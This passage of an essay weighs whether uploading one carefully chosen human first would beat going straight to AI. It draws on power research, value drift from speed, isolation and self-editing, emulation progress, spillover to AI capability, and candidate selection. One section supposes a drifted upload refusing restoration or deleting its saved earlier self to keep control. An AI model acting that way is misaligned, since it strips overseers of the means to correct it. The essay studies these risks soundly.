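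*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) gives evidence to the contrary. In its studies, people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help when doing so would damage their reputation. In one study, people who felt more powerful also gave away more in an anonymous dictator game. Perhaps power makes people care less about what others think of them. That would make Hanna more willing to do the right thing when it was unpopular, but also more willing to ignore anyone who told her she was wrong.

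### Three readings of "power corrupts"

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt has at least three possible explanations. Power may make people worse, it may reveal what they were already like by removing what had restrained them, or corrupt people may be more eager to get it. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, found evidence that power profoundly changes people and also that it frees them to express themselves, so more than one explanation may be true.

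Simple algebra shows what each would mean for an upload. Let b be a person's inclination to abuse others before gaining power, where a negative b means an inclination to help. Let p be the amount of power, k a positive constant, and c the person's conduct after gaining power, on the same scale as b.

- If power corrupts, c = b + kp. Everyone gets worse by the same amount.
- If power reveals, c = b(1 + kp). Bad people get worse and good people get better.
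- If corrupt people seek power, c = b. Nobody changes, but people with a high b are more likely to end up in charge.

Suppose a project chooses Hanna carefully, so that her b is −2, and gives her enough power that kp is 5 (all invented figures). If power reveals character, she ends up at −12 and rules very well. If the only problem is that corrupt people seek power, she stays at −2, because the project chose her and she didn't fight for the job. If power corrupts, she ends up at +3. Careful selection still helps then, since a worse person would have ended up higher, but whatever the starting point, some amount of power would be too much.

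The results on honesty in the dictator games look most like the first formula, because honest leaders started lower and seemed to rise as fast as the others. DeCelles and colleagues' results look more like the second, as do two experiments on cheating described by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. In those experiments, powerful people cheated more if they had first thought of arguments for cheating, and less if they had first thought of arguments against it. Sabey takes a similar view of the research as a whole. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), he said "Power is like caffeine" because it strengthens what would normally be there. He advised companies to choose or train the right people before giving them power.

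Bendahan and colleagues mention the third explanation as a reason to distrust observations of real leaders. Their random assignment prevented it from affecting their results, so they didn't test whether it is true. If it is, a project would have to be wary of anyone who was eager to be uploaded first.

Even the hopeful formula is too simple, because a person's inclinations don't reduce to one number. Hanna's b may be −2 towards most people and +1 towards people who break promises. As a water engineer, she has colleagues, contracts and regulators, and could never have cut off a town's supply on her own, so nobody has seen what she would do if she could. Power that strengthened all her inclinations would make her kinder to most people and much harsher to those who break promises.

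### From a few followers to the whole world

The most powerful leaders in these games controlled a little money belonging to three people. An upload that became a singleton would control everything, possibly for a very long time. We can learn little about that situation by extrapolating from the experiments. In the one-off game with three options, going from one follower to three raised the chance of a selfish choice from 39% to 61%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If every further tripling did the same, a leader with 243 followers would be selfish 98% of the time, yet many people run organisations of that size without stealing from everyone in them.

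The games could exaggerate the danger. The leaders were mostly business students of about 21, who may have seen the task as a game whose point was to win money. Also, some people who would take $1.20 from a stranger without a thought would never consider taking the stranger's house.

There are at least as many reasons to think the games understate it. The leaders went back to ordinary life the same day. They couldn't change the rules, punish a critic or surround themselves with flatterers. The games also don't show what years of power would do. Leaders with a single follower did not become more selfish over fifteen rounds, and the leaders who did become more selfish were getting more power at the same time. So the games can't separate the effect of having power for longer from the effect of having more of it.

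In a review of 245 samples, Wei and Jiao (2024) found that feeling powerful made people act more boldly and hold back less. Actual power increased that feeling, but it also directly made people more restrained. One possible explanation is that people with real authority have responsibilities and know that others are watching them. If so, most of the power that psychologists have studied outside the laboratory comes with a source of restraint that a lone upload would lack if nobody could overrule it.

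Some opponents of uploading argue from history, where people have held much more power than in the experiments. They say that large differences in power have always led to abuse, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever before. But many dictators fought their way to the top, so we can't tell from their record what would happen to someone like Hanna. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random, but they give participants almost none. Any prediction of how a carefully chosen upload would behave is therefore a guess based on both kinds of evidence.

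### Did abusing power once pay?

Tom Davidson's case against human rulers relied partly on the point that evolution often rewarded selfishness. A version of this argument applies specifically to power. For most of human history, people who gained power and used it to feed their relatives, win mates and crush their rivals probably left more descendants than people who ruled for everyone's benefit. But anyone who openly planned to do this would have had trouble finding supporters. Natural selection may therefore have favoured people who sincerely intend to rule fairly but whose priorities change once they are in charge.

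If this is right, Hanna could pass any examination of her intentions, because they would be good. She would always have had the tendency to abuse power, as nearly everyone would, but nothing in her life as an engineer would have brought it out. That would make it very hard to choose a safe person. The dictator games only partly support this argument. Most leaders with more power broke the standard they had endorsed, but 13 of the 67 never did, so the tendency is either not universal or easier for some people to resist.

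One reply is that an upload in power would have much less to gain by robbing or otherwise abusing people, because it has lost many human needs. It doesn't get hungry unless someone simulates hunger, it doesn't have to depend on children to look after it in old age, and its backups give it less reason to fear assassins.

However, people's wants can outlast the needs that produced them. People with plenty of food still crave sugar, and people who use contraception still want sex. A faithful copy of Hanna would have her wants even if they no longer served a purpose, and engineers who removed them would no longer be making a faithful copy. The copy would also have a new reason to fear rivals, because they might be able to switch her off. Rulers who have all the wealth they could use still do terrible things to keep power.

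The reply also works better for greed than for revenge. Some people who worry about giving anyone this much power imagine a ruler who keeps a murderer in an artificial hell almost forever. That ruler might need nothing and might think of the punishment as justice. Hanna's belief that promise-breakers lose any claim on her help is far milder, but she doesn't hold it for gain, so having everything she needed would give her no reason to drop it.

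## What speed, isolation and editing could do to a copied mind

On her first day as an upload, Hanna would have the same faults she had as a water engineer, but her character might soon change. Engineers would probably run her much faster than a human brain, which would isolate her from everyone living at ordinary speed. Sooner or later, someone would also try to make her more intelligent by editing her brain. Speed, isolation and editing could each cause value drift, which is a change over time in what a mind wants, especially a change it would have rejected beforehand.

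### Speed

At 1,000 times human speed, Hanna would get through a forty-year career in about fifteen days. If a committee reviewed her conduct every January, she would live through 1,000 years between reviews.

Nobody has lived that long, but psychologists have followed ordinary adults for a decade or two. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* covers 1,599 Dutch people who answered questions between 2008 and 2020 about how much they cared about values such as power, security and the welfare of others. For each value, the researchers ranked people against one another and compared the rankings from different years, using a correlation that would be 1 if nobody changed places. It averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. Much of the movement between neighbouring surveys is probably noise in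 people's answers, while the further drop over twelve years reflects slow drift.

Suppose that fall continued at the same rate for ever. Neighbouring surveys were two years apart on average, so the correlation shrank to about 0.83 of its earlier value in ten years. Leaving out the noise, the correlation between someone's old and new values after t years would be 0.83^(t/10), which halves every 37 years. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 37 years in about two weeks. After a calendar year, we could infer almost nothing about Hanna's current values from her original ones.

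That is probably too pessimistic, because people seem to settle down as they age. Over the twelve years the correlation was 0.34 among Millennials, the youngest group, and 0.47 among baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed German peace activists for 18 years from an average age of 28. The biggest average shift, towards social order, politeness and tradition, was only half a point on a nine-point scale. If drift slows and eventually stops, Hanna might be much the same person after a thousand years, but human lives are too short to show whether drift does stop.

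The direction of drift is fairly encouraging. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used eleven years of data on 10,860 people and found that concern for all people and for nature became relatively more important throughout adult life. But according to the theory they relied on, people's values develop largely through their commitment to social roles, such as those at work and in a family. A lone upload might have no family and no colleagues who could keep up with her, so her values might develop in another direction.

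### Isolation

Hanna would wait nearly three hours for someone to finish a ten-second sentence, and eleven months for an answer from a colleague who slept on a question for eight hours.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares a fast upload to a person locked in a room where a year passes for every day outside. The person would have no contact with anyone and would come out a year older. An upload would be better off, because it could use the internet, work on something else while waiting for a reply, and avoid ageing. It could also slow down to talk to people, though it would lose some of the time it had gained. The essay warns that people who do research without outside criticism easily pursue ideas that lead nowhere or make small mistakes that ruin the work. Hanna could do the same even if she never felt lonely.

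The harshest evidence on isolation comes from prisons. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* cites a meta-analysis that linked solitary confinement to worse symptoms of mood disorder (by 0.41 standard deviations), psychosis (0.35) and aggression (0.38). The harm may also outlast the confinement. *The body in isolation* reports that former prisoners in North Carolina who had spent time in solitary were 24% more likely than other former prisoners to die in their first year after release.

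Solitary confinement may not have caused all of this. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared prisoners who had been in solitary with prisoners who hadn't, but prisons don't choose people for solitary at random. Prisoners who are already ill or violent may be more likely to end up there. Solitary also involves a small cell, a loss of control and often punishment. Hanna could have a comfortable virtual house and be free to leave it. She would lack company, as the prisoners did, but these studies can't separate the effect of that from the effects of the other conditions.

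Astronauts are a closer comparison because they are healthy volunteers with interesting work. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, gave questionnaires to twelve men who each spent between 168 and 215 days in space. Early in the missions, the men's scores rose for pleasure and power (status and control over people or resources) and fell for benevolence (care for the people one deals with often). One would not want either change in a superintelligence.

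The changes were also temporary. Power and pleasure became less important later in the missions, and benevolence recovered towards the end and after the men came home. But twelve people is a very small sample, and they had the company of crewmates and mission control throughout. They also knew roughly when they would go home, whereas a lone upload might never do so.

Psychologists have given similar questionnaires to people on polar expeditions and in mock spacecraft. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes the longest simulation in the Mars 500 project, in which six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days. Sandal and Smith report that in earlier simulations benevolence fell as crew members lost interest in group activities and wanted more privacy. So isolated people may care less about their companions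 partly because they have grown tired of them.

Engineers could give Hanna companions that run at her speed, such as copies of herself, though she would then no longer be a lone upload. Companions might keep her sane without preventing her values from changing, since people isolated together can change together. *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior* describes an isolation experiment in which five crew members' goals became more alike while the sixth member's moved away from theirs.

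Simulated friends are another possibility. If Hanna designed them herself, they would probably agree with her too often to correct her. Friends who could really argue with her would need minds of their own, and if they also had a say in what she did, the result would be much like a community.

### Enhancement by blind selection

In an online essay, Alex Mennen considered how Shulman's method of altering many copies and keeping the best might affect an upload's values.

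Nobody understands brains well enough to design a better one, but evolution produced human intelligence without design. Mennen therefore argued that an upload could imitate evolution by changing its copies at random and starting each new round from the copy that was best at solving hard problems. Hanson doubted that this would achieve much, because nearly every random change to a brain would do harm. Mennen replied that brains are surprisingly resilient, since some people still function after surgeons have removed half of their brain. Even if only one change in a thousand helped, the upload would just have to find that one.

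The tests would reward intelligence, but a change that made a copy better at solving problems could also affect how much it cared about other people. Nobody understands how brains produce either trait, so nobody would know how to improve one without changing the other. Mennen expected that an upload that edited itself carelessly would probably become as dangerous as a badly designed AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how the changes could build up. Suppose each round tests 1,000 altered copies and keeps the one with the highest score, and the copies' compassion varies along a bell curve with standard deviation s. If compassion is unrelated to test scores, the winner's compassion moves up or down at random, and the typical change after n rounds is s√n, or 10s after 100 rounds. If compassion has a slight negative correlation of −0.1 with test scores, it tends to fall each round. The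 best of 1,000 scores is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so each round lowers compassion by about 0.1 × 3.2s = 0.32s. These losses add up to about 32s after 100 rounds because, unlike the random changes, they don't cancel out.

Such a correlation could easily arise. A copy that cared less about other people might be less easily distracted, and one desperate to avoid deletion might try harder on the test.

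Mennen thought the upload might still avoid disaster. It would eventually understand itself well enough to make further improvements without changing its values much, and this might happen before they had changed too far. Long gaps between rounds of improvement would help, because each improved mind could work out how to make the next round safer. The upload could also stop when it was only a little cleverer than a human and design a safe AI instead.

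He expected that an upload enhanced like this would be more likely than a machine to produce an outcome between the best possible future and extinction. He also thought it slightly more likely to produce something worse than extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. One commenter was much more pessimistic and expected a mind that still wanted people around and still enjoyed power or cruelty, but had lost its compassion. Mennen answered that much depends on how the mind changes. If Hanna still cared about all the same things in slightly different proportions, she might create a world that her old self would have liked. If she lost one of her concerns entirely, the result would get worse as she became more powerful.

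*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives some reason to doubt that blind selection would get far. It lists the ability to test changes against each other as an advantage of emulated brains, but predicts that people would still have to work out what makes an emulated brain smarter.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also thought that nobody could upgrade an upload without understanding the brain in detail. Evolution adapted the brain's parts to work within narrow limits, and just changing the balance of its chemical signals can trigger schizophrenia. He warned that the danger of insanity grows as people move an enhanced human further from the brain's natural design, and that an evil enhanced human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He accepted that a nice human has a head start on morality, but argued that designers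 could make an AI able to change itself safely, whereas evolution gave the human brain no such safeguards. This advantage over uploads is smaller for today's trained AI systems.

### The pacifist and the pills

If Hanna went mad, other people would probably notice. They might not notice a series of small changes, and she might not object to them. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows he would kill people after taking it. Then someone offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

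Suppose Gandhi is willing to take five pills that weaken his reluctance to murder, but no more. After the fifth he has 95% of his original reluctance, so the man deciding about the sixth cares a little less about pacifism than the original Gandhi did. If every version of him is comfortable with losing another 5%, he will keep taking pills until he is a murderer, even though nobody tricks him and each choice seems reasonable to him at the time.

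Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance to stopping at five pills. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Gandhi could also recognise that his later selves will reason as he does and treat the first pill as a decision about all the others, in which case he might refuse it.

Both methods would be harder for a lone upload. If Hanna ruled the world, she could take back anything she had given a friend to hold. She could build a machine to enforce her promise, but by the time she wanted to break it, she might be much cleverer than when she built the machine. Gandhi also knows exactly what each pill does, whereas after a round of blind selection, Hanna would know that she was better at solving problems but might have no idea what else had changed.

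### Catastrophe by accident

Hanna could keep all her values and still do terrible harm by mistake. Some critics of uploading imagine a kind superhuman who accidentally kills everyone with a physics experiment. Others worry that such a mind, after thinking alone for a very long time, might decide that everyone would be better off merged into one mind, and then merge them.

Rare accidents are more likely to happen over a longer life. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each subjective year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p were one in a million (an invented figure), the chance would be 0.1% over a thousand subjective years and 63% over a million. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through a million subjective years in a thousand calendar years.

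People who are less worried reply that a superhuman mind would be much better at foreseeing risks. If so, p would fall as Hanna learned. If it started at one in 10,000 and halved every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 1.4%, whereas if it never fell, a catastrophe would be almost certain within 100,000 years. But her power would also be growing, so mistakes that were once harmless could become fatal, and her caution would have to improve faster than her power.

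This calculation may also exaggerate the danger of speed, because thinking alone does no damage. If Hanna spends a thousand years considering one experiment, the world faces the risk of only one experiment, and she has had a long time to find any flaw in it. But the flaw might be in an assumption she has never thought to question. Intelligence does little to reduce myside bias, so she might spend much of that time finding more reasons to go ahead.

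### When the upload is its own judge

Cole Wyeth, a researcher who wants to upload more than ten people, points out that people usually endorse how their values have changed. Few adults want to go back to the priorities they had at five. A critic answered that this is mostly because people judge their old values by their new ones. Hanna would approve of the change whether she had become wiser or crueler, so her approval is very weak evidence that the change was good.

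It would be better to ask the earlier Hanna whether she would accept the change. That test isn't perfect either, since she might refuse to become someone who helps people who break promises, a change many of us would consider an improvement. But it would at least catch the changes that would horrify her.

Saved states make this test possible. Engineers could store Hanna as she was on her first day and later restore her, or wake her up and ask what she thought of her successor. But a lone upload in charge of everything would also control the saved copy. If she had drifted far, she might see restoring the old Hanna as handing the world to a naive stranger, and she could refuse or delete the file. Restoring her automatically every calendar day would limit each run to about 2.7 years of experience, but she would lose whatever she had learned unless she left notes, and her notes could pass on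 some of the drift. Someone else would also have to control the timer.

Waking the old Hanna as an adviser is more promising, especially if she could veto her successor's plans. But the lone upload would then have to share power with another mind. The old Hanna would also be arguing with someone who had centuries more experience and knew exactly how to persuade her.

Hanna could also decline risky edits. This would protect her from blind selection, though speed and isolation could still change her. Declining would be easiest if she had no rivals, since she could then wait for centuries until she understood the brain well enough to change it safely. While she still had rivals, another project might be enhancing its own upload as fast as it could. Hanna might reasonably decide that a small change in her values was better than letting that project win, and she would face the same choice again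 whenever it caught up.

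## Whether trying to upload a human first would make things worse

Hanna's faults matter to the world only if somebody manages to upload her, but a project that tried for twenty years and failed could still produce research that helps other people build dangerous AI. If the project succeeded, the world would still have to deal with AI later. How worrying these risks are depends partly on how far brain emulation has advanced.

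### Brain emulation at the end of 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, for a small worm and for fruit flies, but not for any mammal. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included only 104 that experts had fully checked.

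Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. But they estimated the connections from coarse brain scans, and the simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

The most advanced work is on flies. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model of a fly's brain from its connectome. The model has more than 127,000 neurons and only one number to adjust, the overall strength of the synapses. It got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a version of this model controlling a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate.

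The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* described the demonstration as a complete brain in a virtual body. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. The engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals should affect the body, and separate software trained to imitate real flies controlled the legs. Visual input had little influence on the fly's behavior. The model also leaves out nearly all learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

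An upload of Hanna would need to learn. According to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. Scientists know much less about how synapses change over hours and days than about how neurons fire, because the finest imaging methods destroy the tissue, so scientists can't image the same synapse twice. The rules for these changes also seem delicate. Antidepressants alter people's emotions and lack of sleep impairs memory, while people who have lost a lot of brain tissue can sometimes still think and speak. If engineers got the rules slightly wrong, the upload might sound like Hanna on its first day and then gradually develop a different personality.

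Stanford University is taking another approach. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to build a detailed digital model of the human brain for research and medicine. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that the team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. That is a lot of data per person, but functional MRI, one of the two methods, averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. The model may predict brain activity well, but it would still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense because it wouldn't reproduce the neurons that cause the activity. None of the participants would be uploaded.

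*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guessed that the first human brain emulation might come by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, provided that someone first succeeds with a small brain, but that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Even then, it might be a generic human brain that runs for a short time, without any particular person's memories or character.

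Trained AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while spending on brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions a year.

### What half an upload could do

More than ten years ago, Yudkowsky reported on a series of workshops where everyone had wished that accurate uploads could come before AI. But they worried that the neuroscience needed to make one would first lead to neuromorphic AI, which would have neither a human upbringing nor faithful human emotions. Salamon made a similar point in her talk, saying that uploading needs faster computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, all of which would also help people build brain-like AI.

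The online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses this worry to argue against the whole line of research. It accepts that a real upload would be very helpful and probably worth the risk, but argues that researchers are unlikely to go from nothing to a complete person in one step. They will first make partial brain emulations, which reproduce some of what makes brains capable without being a person. A partial emulation could be just one very accurate model of a neuron, or even the knowledge of how to make one, so it needn't talk or think.

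Suppose a project has worked out how Hanna's cortex learns from a few examples, but has no idea how her brain produces guilt. It can't upload Hanna yet, but an AI company could use the learning method and would have no need for the guilt. The essay's author expects that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do more harm than good, and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

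Machine learning makes this worse. Researchers can't measure everything in a brain, so they will be tempted to train a model until the missing parts work. But it is much easier to test whether a part is useful than whether it is human. The result might behave like Hanna for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because it would learn from experience differently from her. Each gap filled this way weakens the original reason for trusting an upload, which was that its values came from a person. At a 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, raised the related possibility that an emulation might gain some other advantage from losing part of its humanity, which would give people a reason to keep it that way.

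A project could try to keep its discoveries secret, but it would be hard to hide something that needed thousands of workers and a supply of specialised microscopes. It could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work, and any tool able to copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one sooner. Copying a brain without its ability to learn would avoid the most dangerous discoveries, but the resulting person could think for only a minute and wouldn't be much more useful than a language model.

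Some people are already looking for those discoveries. The author mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has talked about finding the brain's "core algorithm".

Let p be the chance that a project finishes, b the amount by which a finished upload would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and h the amount by which partial results would raise it whether or not the project finishes. The project is worth doing if pb > h, and the disagreement is about whether that holds. If b were 20 percentage points and h were 2 (both invented), the project would need a better than 10% chance of finishing. But p and h tend to rise together, because a project that gets close to a working upload has probably discovered a lot about intelligence.

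### How much AI developers would learn

The memo on the AI transition puts h very low. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring AI forward by only about a day. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and $100 million is a small part of neuroscience spending. The estimate is a good reason not to worry about a modest grant for fly research. It is less reassuring about a project big enough to upload Hanna, because it averages over ordinary projects, very few of which discover how people learn.

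Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, discussed the same question with Anders Sandberg at the 2019 workshop. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) reports that they concluded emulation may not help AI research much. Engineers would need to reproduce the low-level behaviour of neurons, but could do so without learning what the neurons were computing. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg worked, the people who knew the most neurobiology were reportedly also the ones who thought it would be hardest to derive AI from a partial emulation.

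Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reply in 2023, when he argued for mapping the brain's wiring. He divides the brain into a large learning system, mainly the cortex, and a smaller "Steering Subsystem" that contains the innate drives. The cortex uses much the same circuits throughout, so small studies have already measured most of what a full map would reveal about how it learns. The drives depend on a few thousand small, odd groups of neurons, which do things like track loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the present rate. A full wiring map could show them which groups to study first. If they found out how compassion works, AI developers might be able to build something like it into a machine without uploading anyone.

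When Byrnes and the essay's author argued about this in 2026, Byrnes accepted that a project aimed at real human uploads would produce dangerous capabilities before it produced uploads. The author was unsure whether mapping alone would do harm, but distrusted the argument for it because many people have used safety to justify speeding up AI a little, with bad results. Byrnes thought this was a reason to examine such arguments carefully, not to reject them all.

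The two defences of brain research are hard to combine. Koene and Sandberg's depends on copying brains without understanding them, which Byrnes thinks is hopelessly impractical. He points out that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time. If he is right, anyone who wants to run Hanna at a useful speed will have to understand how her cortex learns, the discovery he most wants to keep away from AI companies. His argument supports mapping brains to study human drives but counts against uploading anyone.

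The essay allows for two exceptions. Trying to upload a human first might do more good than harm if emulation turned out to be easy, with a direct path and few useful stages along the way. Racing to finish an upload could also make sense if a company like Flourish had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful AI, because the upload project would then have little left to reveal.

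### Facing AI afterwards

Even if the project works and Hanna is the first superintelligence, or at least the first digital mind as capable as a human, people could still build AI later. Bostrom called this a second transition. The world would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI, so uploads would be worth their own risk only if they made AI a good deal safer.

Uploading first is safer only if (1 − u)(1 − s) > 1 − r, where r is the risk from going straight to AI, u is the risk from uploads, and s is the risk from AI once uploads exist. Suppose r is 30% and u is 10% (again, invented numbers). Then s has to be below about 22%, so uploads would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a quarter just to make the two routes equally safe.

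According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom saw several ways uploads might make the later transition to AI safer. He expected that transition to be less explosive, because a new AI would face minds that were already fast and numerous. Those minds would also be closer to the AI in ability than we are, which should make it easier to control. And whoever led in emulation might extend that lead and then develop AI without much interference. He still found the overall effect unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubted that humans could solve the control problem unaided and who expected uploads and AI to arrive at about the same time, which hardly anyone expects in 2026.

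Salamon and Shulman responded to the problem of the second transition by arguing that uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could use a four-year lead to do 4,000 years of work on building AI safely. Salamon added that such uploads would speed up along with the hardware, so computers would no longer seem to them to be getting faster, and they could more easily keep track of their AI experiments.

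The memo's figures are much less generous. A detailed emulation has to update every neuron about 10,000 times per second of simulated time, so at N times human speed, each update must finish within 100/N microseconds. The memo estimates that about 20,000 of the AI chips common a few years ago could hold one person and would need roughly 11 microseconds per update, which would allow five times human speed but not ten. At 1,000 times, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, less than a signal takes to travel between two chips over a network and back. Different hardware or a simpler model of the brain could change this, but nobody has shown that a simpler model would still be the same person.

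An upload running at five times human speed could do 20 years of work during a four-year lead. With 1% of the computing power forecast for AI at the end of 2027, a project could run about 50 such uploads, which would do 1,000 person-years of work in that time. The computing would cost about $70 billion, and 250 ordinary people could do the same amount of work in four years without it.

Some research also can't go faster just because the researcher thinks faster. If Hanna had to train an AI for a month to test an idea, the wait would feel like five months to her at five times human speed and 83 years at 1,000 times. Over four calendar years at the higher speed, she might have 4,000 years to think but could run only four years' worth of such experiments.

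The calculation also assumes that the upload project is in the lead. AI companies are currently decades ahead of it, so somebody would have to hold them back for the project to take the lead.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

If AI stopped improving today, human researchers would have to make the upload mostly by themselves, which would take about 22 years by Schons's guess. The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would allow about 14 years, and a pause of a few months would make no difference.

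AI at roughly human level could speed things up enormously. The memo's author estimated how long an upload would then take:

- 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons learn, since neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them
- 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice
- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain

That comes to at least half a year, and quite possibly much more than a year, because most of these steps have to happen in order. So the rules of a slowdown could matter as much as its length. A slowdown that allowed human-level AI but banned anything stronger might lead to an upload in a year or two. It would also weaken the spillover argument, because AI could already do most of what it might have learned from the partial emulations. But an AI that people didn't trust enough to improve would be writing the software that ran Hanna,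 and they would have to check that it hadn't changed her.

Any slowdown could also collapse early. If the chance of collapse is the same every month, a slowdown with an average life of L years has a probability of e^(−T/L) of lasting T years:

| Average life of the slowdown | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 22 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | almost none |
| 1 year | 37% | almost none |
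| 14 years | 93% | 21% |

Spending more on emulation now would barely improve these odds. By the memo's estimate, $100 million would bring an upload forward by about 0.3 months, because AI would later redo most of the work. Let h now stand for the chance of collapse each month. If an upload takes T months and the money saves d months, the chance that the upload is finished before a collapse only because of that saving is about hd × e^(−hT). This chance is highest when h = 1/T, and for a 12-month project with a saving of 0.3 months, that maximum is only about 0.9%.

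A short slowdown would also make it harder to upload several people. The memo does not compare one upload with a community, but the scanning estimates are relevant to that choice. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Scanning Hanna and the ten other members of her community would take eleven years with the same equipment, or one year with eleven times as much. Most of the work of finding out how neurons learn might need doing only once, and copying Hanna would need no more scans. A project in a hurry would therefore have a strong reason to start with one person, whether or not that was safer.

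## Choosing the person to upload

A project that could scan only one brain would have to choose whose. If power mostly reveals what people are already like, this may be the project's most important decision, and it still matters if power also makes people worse.

### A proposed selection process

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) looks at how people have filled other unusual positions to work out how to choose the person to upload. It assumes that the upload would start as an exact replica of that person and would inevitably become superintelligent.

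Feygin and colleagues took the qualities to look for in a candidate (competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom) from an article on US Supreme Court justices. They advised against a popular election, which they thought might work for a president with some checks on their power. They also suggested recruiting skilled volunteers and training them for a long time, as NASA's first astronaut programmes did, which would also give candidates a chance to change their minds. The Human Genome Project didn't let laboratory staff donate DNA, because they might have felt pressured to. Feygin and colleagues wanted the same rule for uploading and extended it to the families of staff, since researchers could hardly stay objective about a relative's mind.

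The project's ideal candidate is between 21 and 65, friendly, charitable, averse to conflict and happy with life. This person cares about the welfare of everyone, and relatively little about power or tradition. The project would turn away anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses.

Selection would have three stages. The project would first advertise worldwide and ask applicants for basic facts and a short essay. The remaining applicants would then take personality tests, which would be long and tedious to put off people who weren't very interested. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

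Some of these criteria rest on evidence. Mental ability tends to decline in old age, and people who value achievement, stimulation and independence tend to be happier. But Feygin and colleagues gave no evidence that happy people can be trusted with power. *What is malevolence?*, a more recent essay on dangerous personalities, cites research linking well-being to grandiose narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance. So a search for someone who is happy and thinks well of themselves could favour a grandiose narcissist. Avoiding people who value power seems sensible, but the happiness research doesn't support it, since it found almost no link between valuing power and being happy. The hope that a kind person would become a kind superintelligence is an assumption.

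Feygin and colleagues also concluded that the first upload should have experience in AI research and understand its dangers. If possible, they preferred to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one of them went rogue. Hanna, who is 52, honest and patient, would do well on the earlier criteria, but she is a water engineer. The research requirement is also hard to reconcile with the ban on staff and their families, because many people with the right knowledge might be working on the project.

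### Who would volunteer

Any decent project would use volunteers, but the people who volunteer may be unusual. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so they would have to accept the death of their body and a real chance that the copy wouldn't work. Someone who likes their current work might never apply. People who take risks lightly would accept this more easily, as would people who badly want what the upload might get, including immortality and enormous power.

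Even a small change in an advertisement can affect who responds. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, recruited students with two newspaper advertisements that were identical except that one described a psychological study "of prison life" and the other omitted those words. Volunteers for the prison study scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). An advertisement seeking someone to become the first superintelligence might have a much stronger effect.

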